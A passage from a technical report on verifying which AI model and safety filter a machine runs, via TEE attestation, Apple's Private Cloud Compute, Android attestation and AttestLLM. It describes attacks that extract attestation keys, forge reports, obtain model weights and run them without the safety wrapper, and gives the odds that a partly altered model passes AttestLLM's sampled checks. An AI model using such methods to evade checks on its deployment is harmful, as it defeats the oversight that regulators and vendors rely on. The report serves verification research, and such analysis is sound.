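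The attack also reached AI workloads on Nvidia's graphics processors, although the team did not break Nvidia's chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's protected mode, explains that the mode needs a TEE on the main processor, and that anyone who compromises the protected system there also undermines the graphics processor's protection. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a graphics processor in a different computer as their own, while running their workloads without any TEE protection. One of the two applications they tested this way was a front end for a language model.

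With a stolen key, the hospital could run M without F and still return a report to the testing laboratory with its fresh nonce, the measurement of the approved software and a valid signature. If the vendor had used Modelwrap, the copied measurement would still point to the right root hash.

Chuang and colleagues achieved less against AMD's Zen 5 servers. They extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report stealing AMD's own attestation key. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), they said they had obtained attestation keys "in some cases". An AMD server controlled by an attacker may therefore leak secrets, such as a vendor's weights, even when its reports are still genuine.

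### Battering RAM and WireTap

Two related attacks had become public four weeks earlier, on 30 September 2025. Both worked on servers with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* quotes the TEE.fail team calling this difference "critical", because it exposes the chip makers' latest TEEs to attack. Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects a single program, whereas Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is more convenient for a large AI system.

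The figures for the older attacks in this table come from two SecurityWeek articles, *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* and *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

| Attack | Platform | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Brief physical access to the server | $50 | Attackers can read SGX-protected memory and break AMD's attestation |
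| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Attackers get an attestation key within 45 minutes and can forge reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Attackers get Intel attestation keys, pass Nvidia's check without protection and extract secrets on AMD |

The costs leave out the server and the attackers' expertise, and research teams carried out all three attacks. Still, KU Leuven, the university that led the Battering RAM work, warns that data-centre maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The researchers also think someone could tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. So the inspector can't suspect only the hospital. The vendor had the box before delivery, and a key extracted then would still work afterwards.

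*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) reports a software-only attack that lets an attacker forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors.

### One key, many machines

A chip maker's certificate shows that a key belongs to a genuine processor. If someone copies the key out of the processor, the certificate still passes every check. Chuang and colleagues note that with a copied key they could sign forged reports on any computer. A dishonest holder could therefore buy one suitable server, extract its key and sign reports for a hundred cheap machines with no TEE.

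A verifier might catch that fraud by recording and comparing the identifiers in Intel's reports. Each identifier is unique to a processor, so a hundred machines would all appear to be the same one. A cheat who used the key for only one or two machines would be much harder to notice.

The thief doesn't have to attack the machine that holds the secret, either. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret, a blockchain network. The network then sent them a secret that its nodes share. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a customer with a forged report could similarly get the key to a model's weights from the key broker without using a TEE, copy the weights and run them without the safety wrapper. The copies would remain usable even if the broker later refused to renew the server's permission.

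The verifier can't distinguish forged reports from true ones until the chip maker revokes the key's certificate, and the chip maker can't do that until it learns of the theft, which the thief has reason to hide. Suppose the hospital extracts a key on 1 March, the chip maker finds out and revokes it on 1 June, and the inspector next updates her offline laptop on 1 July. For those four months, her laptop accepts any report the hospital signs with that key. After the update, she also has to doubt the older reports from that key, and she can't rely on their dates because a forger can write any date.

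Insisting on the newest firmware would not have helped with TEE.fail. When Intel fixes a flaw in its TEEs, it goes through a process that it describes in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. Machine owners install the updated components, and verifiers can then use attestation to see who has done so. The servers in the TEE.fail experiments had already installed everything that Intel had to offer. (Attestation keys have leaked from phones too.)

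A stolen hardware key doesn't affect a vendor's signed list of hashes or a reproducible build, since neither depends on it. The inspector still knows which files the vendor approved, but she loses her evidence that this machine loaded them.

### The chip makers' position

Intel and AMD both regard these attacks as outside the protection they promise. In its response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel (2025) cited a 2021 paper that had already stated the limits of its memory encryption. Intel also said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. On the day TEE.fail became public, Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the newer work had not changed its position, and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide mitigations. Nvidia's threat model,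 as Gu and colleagues describe it, builds on those of Intel and AMD and also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its connections.

The companies can fairly say that they published these limits before anyone attacked their products this way, but many users rely on TEEs for protection beyond those limits. Chuang and colleagues found applications explicitly designed to avoid trusting the machine's operator, running on hardware that depends on the operator for its physical security. An inspector makes the same mistake if she relies on a report from the hospital's box to protect against cheating by the hospital, which the chip makers never said it could do.

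The weakness also has a technical reason. An earlier form of SGX, for personal computers, protected memory more strongly but supported only 512 MB. Intel gave up some of that protection on servers to support one terabyte. The 140 GB model in Tinfoil's example is more than 250 times the old limit, so returning to the earlier design would rule out most language models. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that is strong and practical at this scale. They report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale.

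Intel offers a stricter mode that checks memory integrity cryptographically on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. An Intel paper on memory protection (2026) describes it as one of TDX's two modes. Intel recommends it as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but has not presented it as a remedy for TEE.fail, which affects the same generations of processors.

Intel's other change would add signed statements that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Three of its engineers published a draft specification for them in July 2026 (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). A verifier could use the statements to see that a report came from, say, a machine owned by a large cloud company. The Ritual employee's review, written earlier in the year, found that the tools for this had not shipped and that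 AMD had announced nothing equivalent. The statements would help a verifier decide which machines to trust, but they would not make a key harder to extract.

### Proving that a machine is in a data centre

Attestation shows what a machine runs but not where it is. Rezabek and colleagues want to add the location by using a second security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which the cloud company certifies. Their design links the TPM's signed record to the TEE's report, so a verifier can confirm that both came from the same machine and that the machine belongs to the cloud company. They built a prototype with Intel's TDX on Google's cloud. The design doesn't yet work with AMD's TEE, which records too little about software that loads after start-up. Most of the designers work at Flashbots, a company whose own TEE-based system the TEE.fail team attacked in a test.

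The drawback is that the verifier has to trust the data centre's operator. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That seems right for most commercial customers, but it is less reassuring for a foreign government, because the cloud company's home government might secretly order it to cooperate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses this risk at length.

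That review also compares what the big cloud companies provide. Amazon signs the reports from its Nitro Enclaves, so a valid report identifies Amazon as the operator. Proof-of-Guardrail and Attestable Audits both used these enclaves, so a key stolen from an Intel server would not help to forge their reports. However, Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Microsoft also supplies a certificate showing that a machine runs in its cloud. Google supplied no such signature for its ordinary protected virtual machines, so the reviewer could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that "looks exactly like one from a GCP datacenter" (Google's cloud). Google was reportedly working on linking the reports to its own machines.

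A group of companies is building a registry of machines, also called Proof of Cloud, for operators that can't or won't sign such a statement. One member, zkVerify (2025), says that several members check and sign every entry, with audits and visits to the facilities, and that anyone can inspect the registry. At the time of the Ritual employee's review, however, people were confirming by hand that particular machines were under a provider's control, the public couldn't yet search the registry, and the automatic checks were only planned. Sending someone to look at every processor is slow and expensive, so this seems unlikely to work for very large numbers of machines. Apple keeps its own hardware ledger for its Private Cloud Compute service.

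Chuang and colleagues mention the stricter option of accepting reports only from individual processors that somebody has confirmed to be in a secure place. A key stolen from any other processor is then useless. But the verifier has to maintain a list of confirmed processors, and an honest operator has to wait for approval whenever it adds a server or replaces a processor.

The blockchain networks affected by WireTap and TEE.fail made a similar choice. According to the same review, every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so, rather than admitting anyone with a valid report.

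Intel's ownership statements should also make it easier to recover from key theft. If the owner resets the machine to its factory state, it receives a new identity, and the statement about the old one becomes invalid. A verifier who demands a current statement would then reject forgeries made with the old key. This helps only if the owner is the victim, because an owner who stole the key would not reset the machine.

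### A box in the customer's building

Proving the location of the hospital's box would achieve very little, even if the method worked perfectly. It would confirm that the box is in the hospital's server room, which the inspector already knew and which is the one place where the hospital can open the case undisturbed. Location is useful evidence about a data centre because the people who guard the machines there have little to gain from cheating, but the people who guard the hospital's box work for the party she is checking.

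A military base has the same problem, although it may be harder to enter than any data centre. Its guards keep strangers out, but they would not stop an engineer sent by their own government to extract a key, so a treaty partner who distrusts that government can't rely on them.

An ownership statement doesn't help much either. If the hospital bought the box, it would sign the statement about itself. If the vendor leased the box to the hospital, the vendor could sign, but hospital staff would still have the machine. A list of approved processors would include the one in the box, so a report signed with the key from that processor would pass.

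The vendor could move the model to a data centre, as OpenAI did for the Department of War, but the hospital wanted a system that works without a connection. The remaining option is to protect the server where it stands. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, which no hospital will install around one server. The health ministry could put its own lock or seal on the case and send an inspector to check it. If the inspector visits every three months, the hospital has about 90 days between visits to carry out an attack that took the researchers about 15 minutes, not counting preparation. The protection then depends almost entirely on whether the inspector would notice that someone had opened the case.

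In the Intel support forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a user named Elod asks the company how to give a machine new keys after its old ones are stolen, how long that takes, and whether an owner could combine the procedure with a physical audit and a locked enclosure.

Attestation still has some value for the box, because most mismatches would not involve an attack on the hardware. It would reveal that a technician had accidentally restored an old backup, or that an employee had replaced F to stop it refusing pharmacists' questions. It would also make deliberate cheating harder, because somebody would have to open the server with special equipment and knowingly forge evidence for a regulator, instead of just changing some software. A ministry might reasonably accept attestation from a hospital, which would risk a lot by cheating and gain little.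 Attestation would be much weaker evidence about a government that wanted to hide a military system, because a government could easily find $1,000 and a skilled engineer.

Better hardware could eventually change this. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort that the Ritual employee describes, aims to build chips with open designs that outsiders can inspect. One of its projects is a four-year programme to develop a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations.

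## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles tasks that are too large for the models on iPhones and other Apple devices. It began in 2024 on servers that Apple designed and owned. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on machines with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors. Apple is still the vendor, but Google is the holder of those machines. The user is a third party who can't see what either company does, so the phone checks each server before sending it anything.

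Apple designed PCC to protect users' data. A server should use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards. Apple's staff should be unable to look inside the server, an attacker should be unable to single out one user, and researchers should be able to check all of this. These requirements concern privacy, but the health ministry's inspector wants to know which model and filter a machine runs. PCC helps her only if the same checks also cover the model.

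### How an iPhone decides whether to send a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 account of the design, describes a procedure that runs roughly as follows.

1. Apple finishes a release of the server software and enters its measurements in a public transparency log.
2. Somebody asks the phone for something its own model can't do. The phone prepares a request that contains the prompt, the model it wants and the settings for running that model.
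3. The phone asks for available servers. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers a small group of them without knowing who is asking.
4. Each server supplies a signed report of its measurements, a public key, and a certificate that Apple issued after checking the hardware.
5. The phone checks the certificate and looks for the measurements among the releases in the log.
6. If it finds them, it encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. If a server's measurements aren't in the log, the phone doesn't send it the request.

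An independent company's relay passes the request on, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

In the terms of RFC 9334, the phone is both verifier and relying party. It runs the check for every request, so users don't have to know it exists. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use the service at hundreds of millions. If Google installed altered software on one of its machines, the measurements would not match the log, and phones would not use that machine.

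Apple itself could still enter a bad release in the log. Researchers could find it by inspecting the software images, which Apple publishes for every release, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish them, or less if the relevant software updates come out sooner. A release logged on 1 June could therefore handle requests until 30 August before anyone outside Apple could inspect it.

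The software that makes the check on the phone also comes from Apple. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered it on an iPhone and a Mac and found that it follows the PCC protocol, with some deviations in how it handles access tokens. They also found that the device doesn't show when it uses PCC and has no setting that restricts it to the local model. On the Mac they tested, proofreading ran on the device, while summarising an email used the cloud. Users can look up afterwards which server software their device communicated with.

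The phone doesn't necessarily check every server that works on a request. PCC servers can validate other servers' attestations on the phone's behalf, according to a copy of the contents list of Apple's Security Guide at ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents. Tinfoil's router does the same for Tinfoil's customers.

### What Apple added for Google's machines

Apple controls its own servers from the factory onwards. It takes high-resolution images of their components before sealing each server and activating a tamper switch, then inspects the servers again when they reach the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process.

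Apple's 2024 threat model includes skilled attackers with physical access to a server, whom Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude from theirs. Apple tries to make attacks on many servers too expensive and too easy to discover, and an attack on one server less useful, though it doesn't claim that a server would withstand such an attack. Each phone encrypts its request so that only a few servers can read it, and the load balancer can't steer a particular person's request to a compromised server. An attacker who compromised one server would therefore get a small, roughly random share of the traffic.

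Google's machines rely on Intel's TDX, Nvidia's protected mode and Titan, Google's own security chip. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from TDX, among other TEEs. Apple says it doesn't rely on such technologies alone and describes three further measures.

| Measure | What it consists of | Threat that Apple names |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware ledger | An append-only record of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, which outsiders can verify cryptographically | Supply-chain attacks, such as tampering before delivery |
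| Two roots of trust | Attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors, for any component that could leak user data if compromised | Supply-chain attacks, again |
| Wider scrutiny of software | Firmware, both layers of operating system and applications all come under Apple's rules on publication and privileged access | Attacks by someone with privileged access outside the protected system, including side-channel attacks |

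A *root of trust* is a chip or key that a verifier trusts without further proof. An ordinary TDX report has one, which belongs to Intel. With two roots, a forger who has stolen an Intel key also needs a key from another vendor. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not be enough. A *side-channel attack* uses indirect signs, such as how long a computation takes, to work out secrets.

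Apple connects the ledger and the two roots with the supply chain, and its June announcement doesn't mention attacks like TEE.fail on a server that is already running. The measures should still help against some of them. Suppose a thief buys an Intel server and extracts its key at home. That server isn't in the ledger, so a report signed with its key should fail, much as it would against the list of approved processors that Chuang and colleagues mention. (Apple doesn't explain whether the phone consults the ledger itself or relies on some other part of the system to do so.)

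A dishonest insider at Google would be harder to stop, because the insider's machine is already in the ledger. The second root might catch a forged Intel report, but Apple doesn't name the pairs of vendors. If they were Intel and Google, Google would make one of the two chips and have physical possession of the other. The vendors would be independent of each other, as Apple promises, but one of them would also be the company holding the machines. Users would then depend partly on Google's reluctance to ruin its own business, which is the reason Rezabek and colleagues give for trusting cloud companies in general.

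InfoQ quotes a systems architect, Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. Apple would presumably reply that Google can't read users' requests, since phones trust only software that Apple has approved. That is a good answer to an order to hand over data, but a weaker one to a secret order to tamper with the hardware.

Not all the protections were in place on the first day. Apple said in June that PCC on Google's cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview.

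### Whether the measurements cover the model

Apple's promises to outsiders are about code. In 2024 it promised to publish "the measurements of all code running on PCC", along with software images that include the operating system, the applications and "all relevant executables". In June 2026 it listed the components that it subjects to the same transparency on Google's machines, from firmware to application code. Apple did not promise in either document to publish the model weights or a reference value for them.

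Apple protects the weights against tampering. On its own servers, "all code and model assets" have the same integrity protection as the operating system on a Mac, so if a technician altered the model on a server's disk, the change should be detected. This protects Apple's choice of model from other people, but outsiders still can't tell which model Apple chose. Tinfoil's customers can trace a measurement to a root hash and from there to files that anyone can download, whereas an iPhone's request only includes the name of a model.

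Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of the design, shows why measuring the code may not be enough. Trail of Bits had already demonstrated an attack that swaps a model's weights as the software loads them. Apple's integrity protection ought to prevent an outsider from doing this on a PCC server, but it does not prevent Apple from supplying different weights.

Apple may well include the weights in some measurement without saying so publicly. As with other secret weights, an inspector could use that measurement only if someone she trusts had confirmed that it corresponds to the approved model.

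Whether a phone can verify the safety filters depends on how Apple built them. Dittmar and colleagues mention that Apple's AI has filters similar to those of other models, but Apple's two papers on PCC don't describe any. If a filter is a program, the promise about code covers it. If it is a model, it would be another model asset, with the same gap as the main model. The blocking threshold could be in the measured code or in a settings file, and according to ConductAtlas, Apple's Security Guide has a chapter on settings and assets that servers can receive while running. A phone could therefore verify that the approved filter program was on the server without being able to verify its threshold.

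PCC gives good evidence about the runtime, one of the seven parts that the hospital's vendor has to identify. It also links an answer to a server that passed the phone's check, because only such a server can read the question. But if the claim is that the answer came from "model M behind filter F", the user has to trust Apple about M and at least some of F.

Without a reference value, outsiders can study the model only through its answers. Apple offers no general chat interface to PCC, so Dittmar and colleagues built their own and ran standard knowledge tests from December 2025 to early March 2026. Google and Apple announced a new model in January. To see whether PCC had switched to it, the team repeated selected questions, got the same answers and concluded that the model had not changed. The matching answers are reasonable evidence against a wholesale replacement, but a slightly altered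 model could easily have given them too, and a knowledge test would hardly reveal a change to a filter's threshold.

When the researchers put five worked examples before each question, as Apple had done in 2024, the model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported. They think differences in configuration and set-up were probably the main cause, but they list a slightly different model on the servers as another possibility. Comparing published hashes of the model Apple tested and the model on the servers would have settled whether they were the same.

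### What researchers have found

Apple gives outside researchers more to examine than cloud services usually do. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the server software, with only minor changes, on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can inspect each release, check that the log is consistent, and modify the software to see how it behaves. They can run only "demonstration models" in this environment, so they can't use it to test the models that answer users.

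Apple also pays people who find security flaws in PCC. The highest reward, $1 million, is for running arbitrary code on PCC through a remote attack. Accessing sensitive user information from a privileged position on the network earns up to $150,000. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, received that sum in 2026 (Belfiore, 2026, *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*).

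Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that he found the flaw, CVE-2026-20685, with the research environment. It allowed an attacker to write files with the highest privileges while a server was starting, and to redirect telemetry (operating data that a server reports about itself) about the server's AI work to a machine outside PCC. Apple had promised that only specific, approved telemetry would leave the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw as medium, at 6.5 out of 10, and records that Apple fixed it in PCC release 5E290.3 by improving validation. The entry is dated 18 May, about ten weeks before Sentry published his account.

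Apple's openness worked in this case, since someone outside the company found a serious flaw and Apple fixed it. Attestation could not have exposed the flaw, because it was in Apple's own approved software.

Apple publishes source code for only some components, under a licence that limits its use. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds the way they can with Debian or Tor Browser. They have the finished programs, but Apple removed the internal names that would make them easier to read. A researcher who reads the published source code therefore can't be sure that the servers behave as that code specifies.

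Dittmar and colleagues found a case in which Apple's servers apparently don't follow the published code. In that code, a server checks the signature on one of the tokens that show a device may use PCC. In their tests, the servers accepted tokens without a valid signature. A "one-time" token also worked for between two and five requests. Neither discrepancy gave strangers access, because a request still needed a valid token, and the researchers suspect that Apple hasn't turned on the signature check. But if the servers don't apply one safeguard in the source code, reading the code isn't enough to establish that they apply the others. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

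### The commissioned audit

A phone can verify Apple's certificate for a server but can't check how carefully Apple inspected the server before issuing the certificate. Apple pays an accounting firm, EY, to examine that process and produce a SOC 3 report, a standard type of public report on a company's internal controls. Apple publishes a new report every quarter, covering the previous 12 months.

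EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls over preparing servers for PCC were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part before a server gets a certificate. The server must pass five checks run by an automated toolkit, which compares the server's measurements with the approved values in the log during the process.

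The audit is useful evidence about Apple's own machines, but it covers only servers with Apple's chips, and its period ended before Apple announced the move to Google's cloud. EY states that it gives no opinion on the "performance or integrity" of Apple's AI services, so the audit can't make up for the missing reference value for the model. Even before Google joined, PCC relied partly on other companies for physical security, because Apple used data-centre space supplied by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. EY did not examine physical security at those companies' sites.

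EY wrote the report for Apple, Apple's business customers and members of its research device programme, and states that other readers may not rely on it. A ministry inspector could read it for background but would have trouble citing it as the basis for an approval.

### What remains closed on Google's cloud

Apple promised in June to publish all the binaries and research tools for Google's machines, and to update its Security Guide later in the year. It also promised participants in its bounty programme access to live PCC servers in a research mode. This would be better than a simulation on a Mac, which can't show much about how Google's hardware behaves.

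Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source *host stack* (the software on the physical machine underneath the protected system) for PCC. Outsiders should therefore be able to read the source code of a layer that cloud companies usually keep private. Apple still has not published the source code of many of its own components.

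According to InfoQ, as of July Apple and Google had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions take part. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, asks what evidence users can get about where PCC processed a given request. Attestation alone doesn't show the location. The hardware ledger could in principle link a server to a place, but Apple's description of it doesn't mention locations.

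## Models on phones: what platform attestation covers

With Private Cloud Compute, an iPhone checks a remote server. Checking the phone itself is harder, because its holder may have years to tamper with it. Suppose the hospital gives its nurses Google Pixel phones, whose built-in model, Gemini Nano, summarises their notes. The health ministry's inspector wants to know which model and filters one of these phones runs. Phone makers have several tools that could help her, but designed them mainly to protect the operating system and the apps.

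### Verified Boot and key attestation

*Android Verified Boot* checks the operating system as a phone starts. Each piece of start-up software checks the signature or hash of the next one before running it. A small block of signed data, VBMeta, contains hashes for the start-up software and root hashes for the larger system partitions, which dm-verity uses to check those partitions as the phone reads them. An owner can switch off this protection by unlocking the *bootloader*, the program that loads the operating system. Unlocking it erases the owner's data and makes the phone show a warning whenever it starts.

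Verified Boot gives an outsider no evidence that she can take away and check. *Key attestation* does. An app asks the phone's TEE, or a separate security chip, to create a new key, and passes on a random challenge from the app's server. The hardware returns a certificate for the key that contains:

- the challenge;
- whether the bootloader is locked and whether Verified Boot succeeded;
- the public key that verifies the operating system, and the *VBMeta digest*, a hash of all the data that Verified Boot relies on;
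- the version of the operating system and the dates of its security updates.

On phones with Google's services, a chain of certificates links the attestation certificate to Google's root key. Any app can request the attestation certificate, and any server with a copy of Google's root certificate can check it.

The VBMeta digest serves the same purpose as a server's measurement and has a similar gap. It covers the system partitions, which don't change between updates. Apps and files that the phone downloads later go into a separate data partition, which must stay writable, so the digest doesn't cover a downloaded model.

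### Play Integrity and App Attest

Many developers use a simpler service, Google's Play Integrity. An app requests a verdict on whether it is the version that Google Play distributed and whether the phone meets one of several levels of integrity. Google's servers produce the verdict, and the developer's server reads it. The developer learns the phone's level but not its VBMeta digest.

Apple's App Attest covers a single app. The Secure Enclave, a protected processor in the iPhone, creates a key for the app, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device and to that app. The app then uses the key to sign its requests to the developer's server. Simon Støvring, a developer quoted in Tsai's *Attestation News* (2026), welcomed App Attest's arrival on the Mac because it will let him protect the servers behind his app's AI features.

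| Tool | What it covers | Who signs | Who can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified Boot | The system partitions | The maker of the operating system signs the software | Nobody outside, because the phone checks itself |
| Key attestation | The bootloader's state, the VBMeta digest and the update dates | The phone's hardware, under Google's root key | Any app, on behalf of any server |
| Play Integrity | A verdict on the app and the phone | Google's servers | A developer, about phones that run the developer's app |
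| App Attest | A key's link to an Apple device and one app | Apple, and then the key itself | A developer, about the developer's own app |

The inspector can't use any of these tools to find out which language model the phone uses. Key attestation is the most useful to her, since she could install an app on the nurse's phone and learn exactly which system image the phone booted.

### Google's public logs

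The inspector also needs a reference value for the digest. Google publishes one in a log for every factory image for the Pixel 6 and later phones. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, each log entry consists of the image's VBMeta digest and its build fingerprint, a readable name for the version. The log protects against someone who steals Google's signing key and signs an altered system image, because that image's digest would be missing from the log.

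Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains how an owner can check a phone. The owner connects it to a computer, reads off the fingerprint and digest, then uses a free program to check whether the log contains them. Third parties continually check that Google has not changed or removed entries. The phone's operating system supplies the digest here, so an altered system could supply an official digest instead of its own, much as an altered phone could mislead Signal's script. A digest from key attestation is better evidence because it comes from the protected hardware.

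In 2026 Google extended its logs to its own Android apps and to Mainline modules, parts of the operating system that update separately. In *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, Google promises an entry for every production app released after 1 May. According to Google's description of the log, each entry contains the app's name, its version number and the SHA-256 hash of its *APK*, the file used to install it. The first version of this log had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it.

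An older log contains a test entry that Google added by mistake. Google writes that it cannot delete the entry, "which proves that no one can hide malicious entries, either." That claim is too strong, because without independent witnesses Google could still show different readers different versions of the log. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, who helped announce the extension, calls the record "independently witnessed", but Google describes joining a public network of witnesses for the app log as a plan.

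The logs would still make it hard for Google, or a government giving it secret orders, to send one person a special version of an app, because that version would either appear publicly in the logs or be detectable by its absence from them. But Google's apps are mostly closed source, so a log entry identifies a file without showing outsiders what the file does.

### How the model reaches the phone

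Apps use Gemini Nano through AICore, a system service that, according to Google's *About Android AICore*, is available on devices with Android 14 or later. Google signs AICore and updates it separately from the system image. Bayton's *AICore*, an entry in a database of preinstalled apps, lists the service's APK at 1.4 to 5.4 MB. That is far too small to contain even the smaller of the first two Gemini Nano models, whose 1.8 billion weights take up about 900 MB at 4 bits each.

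AICore gets the model as a separate download. According to Google's developer documentation, AICore has no direct internet access, so its requests go through Private Compute Services, an app whose source code is public. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) lists a download-only channel in that app that accepts only "pre-specified global ML models". The word "global" suggests that Google doesn't use the channel to send one user a special model. However, the paper is older than Gemini Nano, and it also states that the features using these models can be closed source.

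Google's published descriptions of its logs cover system images, operating-system modules and APKs. They do not mention model files. The inspector could therefore confirm that the nurse's phone has an official Pixel system and an official copy of AICore, and still have no reference value for the weights. (AICore should be in the app log if Google has updated it recently. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* notes that apps last updated before 1 May are not included.)

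Hashes of the model files on the phone would not be quite enough either. After an update, AICore keeps both the old and new models for up to three days so the phone can revert, according to a Google support article quoted by 9to5Google (2026). During that time, the inspector would also need to know which one the phone was using.

Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, explain that Google trains the model to be safe and filters both the prompt and the answer before an app receives the result. For some apps, Google also adds a LoRA block, a small set of extra weights that adapts the model, and includes safety examples when training it. Two apps on one phone may therefore use the same Gemini Nano with different additions. Zhang and Couque don't explain how the filters reach the phone or where their thresholds are stored. The app log covers the filters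 if they are inside AICore's APK, but not if they are downloaded separately, as the weights are.

Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers who build on Gemini Nano "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps. These developers cannot verify the weights any better than the inspector can, because Google gives them access to the model through AICore but does not publish a hash of the weights.

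Google uses attestation to check the phone before delivering the model. Keverenge (2024) reported that Private Compute Services had begun to require key attestation before downloading Gemini Nano, which excluded phones with unlocked bootloaders. Android Authority quotes Google's documentation for a summarising feature with the same restriction. As in RFC 9334's machine-learning example, the attestation gives the vendor information about the device, and the inspector cannot use it to learn anything about the model.

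Apple's on-device model is also part of the system. Apps call it through the Foundation Models framework, which applies Apple's own guardrails to prompts and answers, and iPhones download the model files separately from the apps. App Attest can authenticate an app that calls the model, but it doesn't identify the model. Apple's transparency log covers Private Cloud Compute servers, and Apple does not appear to publish a reference value for the model on the iPhone. In davek's view, no other consumer operating system has reached Android's level of transparency, but davek worked on Android's logs and is judging competitors.

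Chung and Badhe (2026), who both work for Google, examined related questions in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, using public documents on AICore and Apple's framework. They gave AICore some credit for isolating each request and storing neither prompts nor answers, but warned that this does not settle Google's obligations in delivering the model. They left the accountability score undetermined for both systems. Even the lowest positive score required a named owner, or a commitment to review changes or give users some recourse. They tested no devices, so their findings concern what the companies have documented, not how the phones behave.

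### AttestLLM: marks inside the weights

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the model on a device like a phone. Its example of an attacker is a reseller who replaces the model the manufacturer installed. An ordinary phone TEE has only 10 to 32 MB of protected memory, so it can't hold a large model. AttestLLM uses 512 MB of protected memory and checks a few pieces of the model at a time.

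A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Before delivery, the manufacturer adjusts the model's weights slightly so that each layer's response to certain secret inputs encodes a hidden string of bits, on average 20 per layer. The phone stores the secret inputs in encrypted form, with the information needed to read the bits.

1. After every 100 tokens that the model generates, the TEE picks a few layers at random, for example 4 of the 36 in Qwen3 8B.
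2. The phone copies those layers into the protected memory.
3. The TEE runs the secret inputs through each layer and reads the bits.
4. If every bit is correct, the model carries on. Otherwise the TEE resets the device.

A hypervisor running beneath the phone's operating system monitors the memory that holds the weights. This is meant to stop someone from using the marked model to pass the check and a different model to answer the user.

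Because the TEE samples the layers, a partly altered model can pass by luck. Suppose someone has altered 4 of the 36 layers. The chance that a random choice of 4 misses all of them is

C(32, 4) / C(36, 4) = 35,960 / 58,905 ≈ 0.61,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. A conversation of 1,000 tokens involves ten checks, so the chance of escaping them all is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%. But an answer of 200 tokens involves only two checks, and the altered model would escape both 37% of the time. If only one layer were altered, it would survive all ten checks 31% of the time. A completely different model should fail the first check, since every layer would be wrong.

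Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, with 1 to 15 billion parameters, at both 4-bit and 8-bit precision. The test device had an eight-core Arm processor and 16 GB of memory, and ran Android 13. All the marked models passed and all the unmarked ones failed. The marks barely affected the models' accuracy. The team also compared the cost with that of running the whole model inside the TEE, one segment at a time:

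| Method and precision | Extra time per token | Extra energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| AttestLLM, 4-bit | 9.3% | 7.3% |
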